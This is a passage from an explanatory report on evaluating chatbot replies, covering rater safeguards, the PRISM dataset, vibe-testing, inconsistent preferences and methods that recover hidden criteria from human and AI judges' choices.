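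Lowe and colleagues kept only the overall score, which had a kappa of 0.63 in the main study. Informativeness was still too unreliable. Raters agreed fairly well on whether replies were on topic (kappa 0.57), but those scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the overall score, and the researchers doubted that they added much. The overall score accounted for 52% of the variation in the topic scores (0.72 squared). Some of the remaining variation would have been noise, but some might have shown why a reply scored badly.

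Agreement also improved slightly when raters gave the overall score first, on a separate page.

### A current procedure

*Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (Joko, 2026) describes a more controlled procedure for collecting separate judgements, which also appears in *FACE* (2025). It was designed to prevent common problems: raters skip the earlier messages, misunderstand the definitions, get distracted by a crowded page, or click at random.

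The material was 467 conversations between people and nine film-recommendation systems, containing 2,235 replies. The 109 raters came from Prolific. They had to live in an English-speaking country and have at least 1,000 previous submissions and a 100% approval rate. They then worked as follows:

1. They passed a quiz on the definitions, as Sun and colleagues' crowdworkers had.
2. They judged every reply in a conversation before judging the conversation as a whole.
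3. Along the way they met hidden test items, to which experts had already agreed the answers. Raters who matched the experts less than 30% of the time were out.
4. Three people answered each question, and more joined if there was a tie.

A batch of 20 conversations paid £6 and took about 40 minutes, which is £9 an hour and about eight seconds per judgement. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure:

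| Quality | What raters judged | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether a reply makes sense and meets the user's interests | 0.61 |
| Interestingness | Whether a reply makes the user want to continue | 0.38 |
| Understanding | Whether the assistant understands the request and tries to fulfil it | 0.50 |
| Task completion | Whether the user finally accepts a suggestion | 0.48 |
| Efficiency | Whether a suitable suggestion comes within the first three interactions | 0.29 |
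| Interest arousal | Whether the assistant tries to interest the user in something new | 0.23 |
| Overall impression | How well the assistant performed | 0.57 |

Agreement on all of these except interest arousal was higher than in an earlier dataset that covered the same qualities. Joko takes this as a sign of better annotation. But the earlier dataset contained conversations between two people, while this one covered systems of very different quality, and raters agree more easily when some replies are obviously bad.

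Raters agreed only weakly on efficiency and interest arousal, even with a quiz and hidden tests. Careful raters may still disagree about whether a suggestion is "suitable" or an attempt is "new", which attention tests cannot resolve.

### What the safeguards catch and what they remove

The 30% rule is lenient. Questions had two to five possible answers, and someone guessing would match the experts about 31% of the time if the hidden items had the same mix of questions as the rest. The rule alone might therefore let through about half of the people who only guessed, though they would also have had to pass the quiz.

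A stricter rule could remove good raters. Suppose 70% of careful people would give the expert's answer to a question about whether a reply is interesting. A careful rater would score about 70% on such questions, so a cut-off of 80% would exclude most careful raters. Hidden items work best when the wrong answer is clearly wrong, such as calling a horror film a good match for someone who asked for a children's cartoon.

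As a check, Siro and colleagues had crowdworkers in *Context Does Matter* state how many messages they had seen and name the last film in the reply. The researchers rejected 10% of tasks and collected new answers. Such checks can show that someone has read the conversation, but not that they understood the definition.

Other safeguards require a minimum level of agreement. Lowe and colleagues removed anyone whose kappa with other raters fell below 0.2, so their reported kappa of 0.63 covers only the raters who remained. For *Interpersonal Memory Matters* (2025), a study of chatbots that bring up past conversations, six students had to redo a day's work whenever their agreement fell below 0.6. Their final kappa was 0.70. Some students probably corrected real mistakes, but some may have changed a considered answer to match their colleagues.

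| Safeguard | What it catches | What else it may remove or change |
|---|---|---|
| Approval record on the marketplace | People whose work others have often rejected | Newcomers, and people with an unfair rejection |
| Quiz on definitions | Misunderstandings | People who use the word differently and don't adopt the researchers' meaning |
| Judging reply by reply | Skipping to the end | Raters may base their overall impression on the scores they have just given |
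| Questions about the text | Not reading | Careful people who miscount |
| Hidden items with expert answers | Guessing and inattention | People with good reasons to disagree with the experts |
| Minimum agreement with other raters | Random answers | Minority views |
| Redoing work after low agreement | Slips and forgotten rules | Honest disagreement |
| Extra raters for ties | Items without a winning answer | The record looks settled if researchers publish only the final label |

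Most of these losses are acceptable in a prescriptive project, but they matter more in a descriptive one, because removing people who disagree with the majority removes part of the finding.

### What researchers report about their raters

Readers can judge these trade-offs only if researchers describe what they did. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. They used an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract the details, after checking it on 72 tasks that people had labelled. The model matched the agreed answers 80% of the time, about as often as two people working separately matched each other (79%).

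Papers usually reported where the raters came from (90%) and how many items they judged (86%). They were much less likely to report the details a reader would need to assess the judgements, though this improved over time:

| Detail | Reported in 2018–2021 | Reported in 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines that others could reuse | 20% | 40% |
| Training for raters | 13% | 21% |
| Raters' language proficiency | 18% | 26% |
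| A specific rate of pay | 18% | 32% |

Researchers may have taken steps they didn't report, such as training their raters. The true rates across the field may be lower, because the search favoured papers that mention human annotation in the title or abstract.

In 2022, a major group of conferences introduced a checklist that asks researchers to describe their annotation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no clear jump in reporting afterwards; it was already improving, and it improved more slowly after 2022. They also found that papers in which people evaluate a model's output give less detail than papers that build a dataset. A reader who wants to know which of two chatbots is more helpful is therefore likely to learn less about the raters than a reader of a dataset paper.

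They recommend that papers make the guidelines available and report recruitment, training, expertise, language proficiency, pay, quality control and the number of raters per item. For subjective questions, they recommend also reporting relevant facts about raters' backgrounds, such as age or nationality.

*Context Does Matter* suggests adding how much of the conversation raters saw, which has no separate category among the review's 26. Researchers should also report how many people each safeguard removed. Joko gives the 30% rule but not how many raters failed it, so readers can't tell whether it excluded a few careless people or a large share of those who disagreed with the experts.

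## PRISM and the practice of asking users for their own reasons

Ratings are easier to interpret when readers know who gave them and why. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people describe how a chatbot should behave, talk to several chatbots, score the replies and comment on the conversations. The published data link each score to a pseudonymous profile of the person who gave it.

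Kirk had warned in 2023 against relying on a few crowdworkers, and the PRISM researchers recruited much more widely. They also took the descriptive approach that co-author Röttger had helped to define, so they gave participants no guideline on what makes a reply good.

### Who took part and what they did

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific in late 2023 and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. About 300 participants in the UK and 300 in the US roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers spread the remaining places across other countries, with quotas to give each region a similar share. Participants were born in 75 countries, but the sample still leaned White, Western and educated, and everyone had to speak English.

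1. Participants answered questions about how they used chatbots.
2. They wrote two to five sentences instructing an imaginary AI how to behave. They also moved sliders to show how important eight listed qualities were to them, and could add others in a text box.
3. They described their own values and gave demographic details.
4. They then started conversations with chatbots, ideally six: two about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial.
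5. Up to four models replied to the opening message, and participants scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't display it.
6. The conversation continued with the top-scoring model, which produced two replies at each turn for the participant to score.
7. Afterwards, participants rated how well the winning first reply had done on seven of the eight qualities, and how much each quality had mattered in choosing it. They could mark a quality as not applicable.
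8. They wrote open feedback on what was good, bad or missing in the conversation.

In total, 1,396 people completed 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Kirk and colleagues describe the written instructions before the sliders, but their codebook lists the sliders first. If participants saw the sliders first, the listed qualities may have influenced what they wrote, as the quiz may have influenced Sun and colleagues' crowdworkers.

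The researchers told the models to keep replies to around 50 words, partly so that length wouldn't influence the scores. Replies averaged 89 words anyway, but few would have been as long as the 356-word necklace list, so the scores are weak evidence about how much detail people want.

### Stated priorities and actual choices

The table shows each quality's average importance in the survey and in participants' explanations of their choices. The spread is the standard deviation of the survey answers, which measures how much they differed.

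| Quality | What participants judged important | Average in survey | Spread in survey | Average importance in choosing a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Being helpful and relevant to my requests | 89.4 | 14.4 | 82.5 |
| Factuality | Being factual and informative | 88.7 | 16.2 | 79.3 |
| Fluency | Being well written and coherent | 86.7 | 16.3 | 82.5 |
| Safety | Not risking harm to me or others | 80.2 | 25.2 | 72.1 |
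| Diversity | Summarising several viewpoints | 75.7 | 20.0 | 66.0 |
| Creativity | Being creative and inspiring | 69.6 | 22.1 | 62.1 |
| Personalisation | Learning from our conversations | 67.9 | 24.6 | Not asked |
| Values | Reflecting my values or culture | 54.3 | 26.3 | 66.9 |

Participants largely agreed that a chatbot should be helpful, factual and fluent. They disagreed most about whether it should reflect their own values, with answers spread widely around the middle of the scale.

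The agreement on helpfulness doesn't show that participants wanted the same kind of response. Someone who wants the long necklace list and someone who wants the short answer could both give helpfulness a 90. The statement also combines helpfulness with relevance, which Sun and colleagues had raters judge separately, so a high score doesn't show which of the two a participant cared about.

On average, the qualities people called important in the survey were also the ones they gave as reasons for their choices. The main exception was values, which rose from 54 to 67. That may be because about 61% of the conversations were meant to be about values or controversy, and participants could skip the values quality where it didn't apply.

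However, Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between individuals' survey answers and their later ratings. Group averages can stay the same even when each person's scores change. Suppose one participant gives safety 90 and creativity 50 in the survey, then reverses the scores when explaining a choice, while another does the opposite. Both qualities average 70 in the survey and in the explanations, although neither person's stated priorities match their reasons.

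Kirk and colleagues suggest several explanations:

- People may struggle to state their preferences in the abstract, or give the answer they think researchers want.
- Someone may care about safety but find none of the available replies safe.
- A quality may not matter in a particular conversation. Someone who cares about safety may ask only about films.
- Someone may enjoy talking to a provocative model during a study even though they wouldn't want one in general.

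There may also be a statistical reason. When nearly everyone rates helpfulness close to 90, the small differences between their ratings come partly from how they happened to move the slider, so they can't predict much.

The two sets of ratings after each conversation matched each other much better. If participants thought the winning reply was creative, they usually also said creativity had mattered in choosing it. As with HelpSteer's scores, part of this match may come from an overall impression of the reply. Safety was the exception, with winning replies averaging 85 for safety but safety averaging only 72 as a reason for choosing them. Safety doesn't help participants choose a reply if all four are safe.

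Kirk and colleagues found that preferences also varied among people who asked much the same question. One such question, whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants. In the US sample, even the most popular model won only 45% of the opening turns in which it appeared, though this is well above the 25% expected by chance with four replies.

### Turning open answers into dimensions

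Before researchers can count open answers, they have to sort them into categories, which is called coding. They typically read a sample, draft labels, merge those that mean the same thing, define each one and apply the final list to all answers. If two people code the same answers separately, their disagreements can reveal unclear definitions.

Suppose four people comment on the short necklace reply:

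| Comment | Possible label |
|---|---|
| "Nice and quick" | Brevity |
| "Too vague" | Informativeness |
| "I still don't know which one to buy" | Informativeness, or giving a usable recommendation |
| "It wasn't helpful" | None without a follow-up question |

The coders need a rule for classifying the third comment. If they put it under informativeness, a designer may add more facts about gold and silver, although the user wanted a recommendation.

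Kirk and colleagues summarised most of their open answers with word counts. They listed the most frequent adjectives, leaving out those in the question, and printed a few random snippets for each. In the written instructions, "factual" came first with 221 uses, followed by "accurate" with 113, and "helpful" appeared 75 times. In the feedback after conversations, "helpful" came first with 437 uses, followed by "informative" with 433.

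Word counts can split one idea among "factual", "accurate" and "correct", or combine opposite ideas under one word. "Human" appeared 106 times in the instructions, but one of the three snippets came from someone who didn't want AI to pretend to be human. The count of 437 for "helpful" also doesn't show what any of those people found helpful.

Kirk and colleagues looked more closely at the answers in the "other" box, which 332 participants (22%) had used. They found 15 common themes, including concise answers, privacy, up-to-date information, accessibility for people with dyslexia and a willingness to admit ignorance, although many of the comments overlapped with the eight listed qualities. Because of this overlap, the 22% isn't directly comparable with the result of Sun and colleagues' paid question about missing dimensions, where only 6% of answers contained anything new.

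Some of the themes conflict. Some participants wanted a chatbot that sounds human, and others wanted one that is open about being a machine. Some wanted neutral answers, and others wanted answers that reflect an indigenous or a Western perspective. A single dimension called "human-like" could cover both sides of the first conflict, but researchers would still have to record whether each person wanted more or less of it.

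### How users "vibe-test" models

People also explain their criteria without being asked. In blogs and videos, users often describe trying a new model on their own tasks and judging how it feels to use, a practice known as vibe-testing. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) used such accounts to find out what users look for.

They first surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through social media, nearly all of them technical users, and 82% had vibe-tested a model. Asked to select the criteria they used, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their workflow. For criteria in users' own words, the researchers turned to public comparisons of models:

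1. They collected 40 reports from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. Each report had to name a model, describe a specific test and include a subjective judgement.
2. Two language models extracted the passages in which somebody tested a model and judged the result. The researchers checked these and removed mistakes.
3. With help from the language models, the researchers labelled each passage with the task, the models and the criteria mentioned.
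4. The researchers and the language models separately drafted lists of recurring criteria, which the researchers merged. "Answer Clarity" and "Clear Output", for instance, both became clarity.
5. A language model relabelled every passage using only the final list and citing the words that supported each label. The researchers then had a language model look for criteria that the list missed and for dimensions that no passage supported.

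The last step checks for gaps more directly than asking trained crowdworkers whether anything is missing. But it uses the same passages that produced the list, so it can't show whether the list would cover new passages. Itzhak and colleagues chose the reports for variety and detail, not to represent users in general, and they acknowledge that the coding remains subjective.

They derived seven input dimensions, which describe what users test, such as how complicated the task is or how much the request leaves unsaid. They also derived eleven output dimensions. One of these is the way users compare replies, such as side by side, and the other ten describe what they judge:

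| Dimension | What users judge |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the reply meets the requirements of the task |
| Clarity | Whether it is readable and well organised |
| Cognitive load | How tiring it is to take in |
| Style and tone | Whether it suits the user and the situation |
| Workflow fit | Whether the user can put it to use without much extra work |
| Friction | Whether the model ignores instructions or is hard to steer |
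| Ambiguity handling | Whether it makes sensible assumptions or asks good questions |
| Reliability | Whether it does equally well on repeated attempts |
| Trustworthiness | Whether it avoids risky advice and needless refusals |
| Anthropomorphism | Whether the exchange feels human or robotic |

The list doesn't include helpfulness. Workflow fit is probably the closest dimension to what Sun and colleagues called "useful", but outside raters would struggle to judge it without knowing how the user works. Someone who reads a single reply also can't judge reliability. Vibe-testing could therefore uncover criteria that matter to users but ordinary rating tasks can't measure.

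To test how much the user matters, Itzhak and colleagues described four imaginary programmers and had language models judge code from each one's point of view. On the original requests, the models preferred OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons when judging as a beginner and 91% when judging as an advanced developer. The researchers suggest that GPT-5.1 tended to give concise solutions, while the smaller model explained more. When they rewrote the requests to suit each programmer, GPT-5.1 won 77% of comparisons for the beginner and 58% for the advanced developer. Much of the original difference may therefore have come from requests that didn't specify what kind of answer the user wanted.

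The researchers also had six graduate students judge pairs of replies, to check the language models' verdicts. The students judged as the beginner or the advanced developer would, not by their own criteria, and chose a winner or a tie on seven dimensions adapted from the list. The beginner, as described to them, wanted code that was "very clear and well-explained", while the developer wanted efficient solutions with little guidance. Each student completed 12 comparisons in about an hour.

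On the original requests, the students agreed with each other 94% of the time (kappa 0.80) and with the language models 89% of the time. But the full test had only 32 comparisons, and the researchers picked shorter ones on which at least two of the language models agreed, which probably made them easier. Agreement was lower on the eight comparisons with rewritten requests, a result Itzhak and colleagues call inconclusive. The test also can't show that beginners would agree with the students, who were only imagining what a beginner would want.

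### Answers without a settled preference

Asking people for their reasons assumes that they have a preference to explain. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often don't, especially when the question is abstract or concerns values.

People sometimes answer a question they have no opinion on, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same political question changed almost at random from one survey to the next.

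In other cases, people construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations stand out. They may judge a treatment with a 90% survival rate differently from one with a 10% death rate, although the two mean the same thing. Psychologists have also found that people may choose A over B but give B the higher score. This could help explain why Dsouza and Kovatchev's students often reached different verdicts when rating than when comparing.

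Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such answers in PRISM by finding people who had scored nearly identical exchanges more than once. Of the 683 pairs they found, 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. For the median participant, the share was 56%. The overall share is lower because some people contributed many consistent pairs. The median is weak evidence about anyone who contributed only one or two.

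In 44 of the 136 cases, the request, the reply and the model were all identical. The researchers sorted these cases by their likely cause:

| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The same reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact, such as confusion or not reading | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message got 47 and 1 |
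| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a remark about insurrection got 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases because the scores were inconsistent. Of these, 25 (57%) were non-attitudes, but that percentage does not apply to PRISM's ratings as a whole.

The causes are also uncertain, because the researchers inferred them from the exchanges without asking the participants. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about such content. They treat the strong link between type of content and cause as support for their categories, but they had used the type of content to help decide the cause.

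Some of the cases may have arisen because participants didn't move the slider. Kirk and colleagues found a spike in PRISM's scores at exactly 50, where the slider started, and at least four of the published examples include a 50. Participants also saw up to four opening replies at once, so the same greeting might score differently depending on the quality of the replies beside it. To the more general objection that raters were careless, Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies remain among raters who pass attention checks.

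Their most striking result comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency didn't cancel out. It isn't known whether removing inconsistent raters would change judgements of helpfulness as much.

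Ghafouri and colleagues don't want companies to stop training models on human feedback, and they think people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. They leave open how common the problem is in other datasets, where the same person seldom judges an item twice. They also haven't tested whether removing inconsistent answers would produce a better reward model.

They accept that a changeable preference can be informative too. If someone chooses reply A three times out of four, a reward model can represent that as a weak preference, with a score gap of about 1.1 under the Bradley–Terry model. But a single choice doesn't show whether the person would choose the same reply again. Companies could have raters judge a small sample of items twice, which would cost much less than repeating everything.

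### When "helpful" means different things

Repeating items can't reveal whether raters understand the question in the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Suppose a user has failed a driving test and asks a chatbot what to do now. Three raters score three replies from 1 to 5, then score them again a week later:

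| Reply | Rater who values information | Rater who values support | Rater who values action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how examiners mark the test | 5, then 5 | 2, then 2 | 2, then 2 | 3 |
| Sympathises with the user | 2, then 2 | 5, then 5 | 2, then 2 | 3 |
| Lists the steps for booking another test | 2, then 2 | 2, then 2 | 5, then 5 | 3 |

Each rater is perfectly consistent, so having them rate the replies again would not reveal a problem. But averaging their ratings makes all three replies look mediocre, when each is excellent by one meaning of "helpful" and poor by the other two.

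The question lacks measurement invariance, which means that it doesn't measure the same construct for everyone who answers it. Formally, a question has this property if

$$P(X = x \mid \theta, g) = P(X = x \mid \theta)$$

Here $X$ is a person's answer, $\theta$ is their view of the quality the researchers want to measure, and $g$ is the group they belong to. If the researchers want to measure informativeness, two people who find a reply equally informative should be equally likely to call it helpful, whichever groups they come from. If people in one group take "helpful" to mean supportive, the equation fails. A consistency check compares a person's answers with their own earlier answers, so it can't detect whether different people mean different things by "helpful".

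Researchers can test for this difference by taking participants from two countries who gave a set of replies the same scores for factuality and fluency, and checking whether one group still scored helpfulness higher. A gap would suggest that people in the two countries use the word differently, though it could also mean they care about some other quality that nobody measured. PRISM's separate ratings would allow a rough version of this test. Researchers can also interview raters about how they understood the question, which takes longer but may uncover a meaning that isn't on any list.

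Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish differences in meaning, which call for a better question, from differences in values, which may call for chatbots that adapt to each user. With a word as broad as "helpful", the two are hard to separate. Someone who scores the sympathetic reply highest may be using the word unusually, or may want sympathy after failing a driving test. Researchers could ask separately how informative, supportive and actionable each reply is, then ask which reply the rater would prefer to receive. If raters agree on the first three questions but not on the last, they probably understand the replies similarly but want different things.

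## Recovering unstated criteria from raters' choices

Researchers can ask raters separate questions only while they still have access to the raters. Many published collections of judgements, including Anthropic's, record little more than two replies and which one the rater preferred. But if the preferred replies differ consistently from the rejected ones, the choices may reveal a criterion that neither the raters nor the guidelines mentioned.

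Researchers can easily test a criterion they already suspect, for example by counting words to see whether raters prefer longer replies. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding criteria that nobody had thought to test. The method looks for recurring differences between replies, describes each one in words, and checks which ones correlate with raters' choices.

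### Turning pairs of replies into named features

The method starts from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Movva and colleagues computed a 1,536-number embedding for each reply in a pair and subtracted one embedding from the other. The result represents how the replies differ, but a person couldn't say what any single number in it means.

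To get differences that people can name, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few ingredients. It approximates each difference as

$$e_A - e_B \approx \sum_{j=1}^{32} z_j\, d_j$$

Here $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the two embeddings. Each $d_j$ is a feature, meaning a pattern of difference that stays the same for every pair, and $z_j$ is how strongly this pair shows it. The value of $z_j$ is positive if reply A has more of the feature and negative if reply B does. Training adjusts the features to make the approximation as close as possible, but only about four of the 32 values of $z_j$ can be nonzero in a typical pair. This limit favours features that recur in many pairs.

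In the necklace example, one feature might represent numbered lists and be positive because reply A is a list. Another might represent making the answer depend on the recipient's taste and be negative because reply B does that. Most other features would be zero.

Researchers choose the number of features. Raising it from 32 to 128 increased the number of distinct features in one dataset from 24 to 72, so the method doesn't establish how many criteria raters have.

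The autoencoder gives each feature a number but no name. To name a feature, the researchers showed GPT-5 five pairs of replies in which it was especially strong and asked the model to describe how the replies differed, for example "uses emojis". They repeated this with different pairs until they had five descriptions, then kept the best one.

They then checked each description on 300 pairs that GPT-5 hadn't seen when writing it. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, judged which reply fitted the description better, or neither. If the description is accurate, these verdicts should correlate with the feature's values. The researchers kept a feature only if the correlation was statistically significant, using a stricter threshold because they were testing many features at once. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed. When they replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, an older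 way of finding the main directions in which data vary, only about five passed.

This test is fairly easy to pass. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a description needs a correlation of only about 0.18, so it may account for just 3% of the variation in the feature. Movva and colleagues therefore treat descriptions as a starting point and recommend reading pairs with a range of feature values.

The last step estimates how each feature relates to winning:

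$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta D + \gamma \ell)}}$$

$D$ is 1 if reply A has more of the feature and 0 if reply B does, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Including $\ell$ means comparing pairs with similar differences in length. If $\alpha = -0.3$, $\beta = 0.6$ and the replies are equally long, raters choose reply A 42.6% of the time when reply B has more of the feature and 57.4% of the time when reply A does, an effect of about 15 percentage points.

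### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets but focused mainly on five: Anthropic's comparisons, PRISM, votes from LMArena (a website where visitors compare chatbots), Community Alignment (a 2025 collection of value-related conversations), and upvotes on Reddit comments. They removed questions with objectively correct answers.

No method can predict every choice, because raters are inconsistent and disagree with each other. To estimate how predictable the choices were, the researchers trained an ordinary reward model on each dataset. They scored both methods by AUC, which is the chance that a method gives reply A better odds of winning in a pair that reply A won than in a pair that reply B won. Guessing scores 0.5.

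| Dataset | AUC of the reward model | AUC of the features | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| Anthropic | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |

The average share is 67%. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten features accounted for much of what was predictable. But the shares don't measure how much of people's preferences the features explain. On LMArena, the features predicted votes nearly as well as the reward model partly because the reward model didn't predict them very well.

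The features did worst on Anthropic's data, where crowdworkers mostly judged by their own idea of helpfulness. About half of the reward model's advantage was lost before the autoencoder was used, since a simple model using all 1,536 numbers in the embeddings reached only 0.647. The embeddings covered only the replies, not the request. Adding information about how the reply related to the request raised the score to 0.674. Some of what made a reply helpful probably depended on the request, which features of the reply alone can't capture.

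Part of Community Alignment includes raters' written explanations, which the method never used. Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 of these with the four features active in each pair. At least one feature matched in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for four features chosen at random from the inactive ones. An explanation counted as a match if it mentioned the same subject as a feature, whether or not the rater liked it. The result is therefore evidence that the features cover things raters notice, but not that the method correctly identifies whether raters like them.

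In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis and colleagues (2025) had a language model read pairs of responses and propose principles that would explain raters' choices, without using embeddings. Movva and colleagues compared this method with their own on five datasets, taking ten features from each method per dataset. Of their 50 features, 43 had a statistically significant link with raters' choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles were usually broader, such as answering directly with specifics, and missed some large effects. Each method found some features that the other didn't.

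### The same feature, liked and disliked

Because the autoencoder learned different features for each dataset, the researchers picked some general ones and had GPT-5-mini look for them in 10,000 pairs from each. Several helped replies win in one dataset and lose in another:

| Feature | Helped | Hurt |
|---|---|---|
| A flippant joke instead of advice | Reddit, LMArena | Anthropic |
| An informal, expressive tone | LMArena | PRISM |
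| A critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |

The datasets also differed on refusals. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered a reply's win rate by 31 points, while in Anthropic's data, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points.

These conflicts don't necessarily mean the groups had different ideas of helpfulness. Reddit users upvoted comments without being asked which was more helpful, and Anthropic's data include comparisons collected for harmlessness. Whatever the explanation, training one chatbot on a mixture of these datasets gives it contradictory signals.

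The criteria a dataset can reveal also depend on how its replies differ. PRISM's replies came from 21 models, and its features mostly concern tone and whether the reply engages with the question at all. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four replies with deliberately different values, so the features concern content, such as luxury travel or social justice. Researchers can check how the replies differ before paying raters, because finding the features doesn't require raters' choices.

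An average effect can also hide disagreement within a dataset. In Community Alignment, using prose instead of a list lowered a response's win rate by 48 points, one of the largest effects in any dataset. Movva and colleagues estimated this effect separately for each person who had rated many conversations. The individual effects had a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42 on the scale of $\beta$. If the effects follow a normal distribution, as the researchers assumed, nearly a fifth of raters prefer prose.

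### Finding features without looking at the choices

Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, had a language model propose features directly. They took 1,000 winning replies from Anthropic's data and 1,000 from Reddit, and processed each set in four steps:

1. GPT-4o compared each reply with five others and proposed five features that set it apart.
2. The researchers grouped similar proposals and kept one from each group.
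3. GPT-4o marked which replies had each feature, and the researchers dropped features found in fewer than 5% of them.
4. They added features one at a time, always choosing the one that most helped another model predict the text of the replies.

The researchers used raters' choices only afterwards. GPT-4 scored replies from 1 to 10 on each feature, and a linear model learned from the raters' choices how much weight to give each score.

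In Anthropic's data, the features with the largest positive weights were "includes educational content" (0.283) and "is structured with clear, distinct sections" (0.206). On Reddit, raters favoured replies that conveyed surprise (0.217), were longer and more detailed (0.170) or had a playful tone (0.159). With 50 features, the method predicted 68.1% of choices in Anthropic's data and 67.9% on Reddit. A list of 14 expert-written features predicted 68.9% and 65.9%. An automatic list can do about as well as an expert one, though on Anthropic's data it needed many more features.

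Choosing features without looking at which reply won keeps raters' biases from influencing the selection. But a selected feature may help predict a reply's wording without mattering to anyone who reads it. Because the researchers drew features only from winning replies, they could also miss a fault so serious that replies with it rarely win.

The two methods also produced quite different lists from Anthropic's data. Bravansky and colleagues' top two features, educational content and clear sections, don't appear in Movva and colleagues' list, which includes direct advice and a neutral tone. Bravansky and colleagues didn't hold length constant, so their top two features may partly reflect longer replies. Each list is one possible description of the choices, and publishing only one would make it look more definitive than it is.

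### When the judges are AI models

Companies increasingly use language models in place of human raters, but the models may not apply the same criteria. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge 27,734 pairs of responses from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM.

One study compared five ways of extracting features. The autoencoder produced 32 features, 18 of which had reliable descriptions, and principal component analysis produced four with reliable descriptions. Both methods predicted the AI judges' choices only moderately well, with AUCs between 0.61 and 0.67. Methods that learned from the choices while building their features reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of those features had reliable descriptions.

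The researchers tested the descriptions with a variation on the earlier test. For each feature, they used GPT-5-mini to judge whether reply A, reply B or neither better fitted the description in each of 100 held-out pairs. They then ran a permutation test, which shuffles the answers among the pairs many times and counts how often chance alone produces a link as strong as the one observed. They used pairs in which the feature was strong, whereas Movva and colleagues had drawn pairs at random from all those where it was present. A description could therefore pass this version even if it failed on pairs where the feature was weaker.

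The AI judges agreed with people about 70% of the time and with each other about 82%. They favoured replies that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes, while people tended to prefer flexibility and accepting uncertainty. Claude and GPT-5.1 were also about six points less favourable than people towards replies that fulfilled harmful requests.

On Reddit questions about law and academia, GPT-5.1 agreed with the upvotes only about 30% of the time, which is strange because random guessing would give 50%. Either GPT-5.1 consistently chose the responses that Reddit users liked less, or there was an error in preparing the data. On legal questions, GPT-5.1 was more favourable towards formal processes and less so towards suggestions such as installing surveillance cameras or filing a lawsuit.

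Claude picked whichever reply came second 61% of the time, although the order was random. Features like these can't reveal that bias because they describe only the text of the replies, not how the replies were presented.

### Predictors and reasons

Movva and colleagues acknowledge that a feature may predict raters' choices without causing them. On LMArena, replies with headings, lists and bold text did 19 points better. Raters may have found these replies easier to read, or the formatting may have made them look more thorough than they were. It is also possible that better models use more formatting but won because of their content.

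Researchers could test whether formatting affects raters' choices by changing only the formatting of the same replies and having new raters compare the versions. If raters still preferred the formatted version, formatting would be a cause of their preference. Researchers would then need to test whether people also understood or remembered more of it, because formatting can sway raters without making a reply more helpful.

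Some predictors are clearly side effects rather than criteria. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a reply's win rate by 34 points, probably because the users hadn't asked about it. For example, a user who wanted elegant outfits for a formal event got advice about renting and thrift shopping, and a beginner who wanted to build a website read about renewable energy. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters described themselves as politically left or centre. In Anthropic's data, replies that explicitly mentioned children did 8 points better, though nobody would include mentioning children in a definition of helpfulness.

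A reward model can still learn such a pattern. It might then give lower scores to responses that mention sustainability, even when a user asks how to cut their carbon footprint.

Length can be either a bias or a criterion in raters' choices. Holding it constant makes sense if raters were choosing longer replies out of habit. But if they were following a rule like OpenAI's against overly long replies, holding length constant would remove part of the criterion the analysis is meant to recover.

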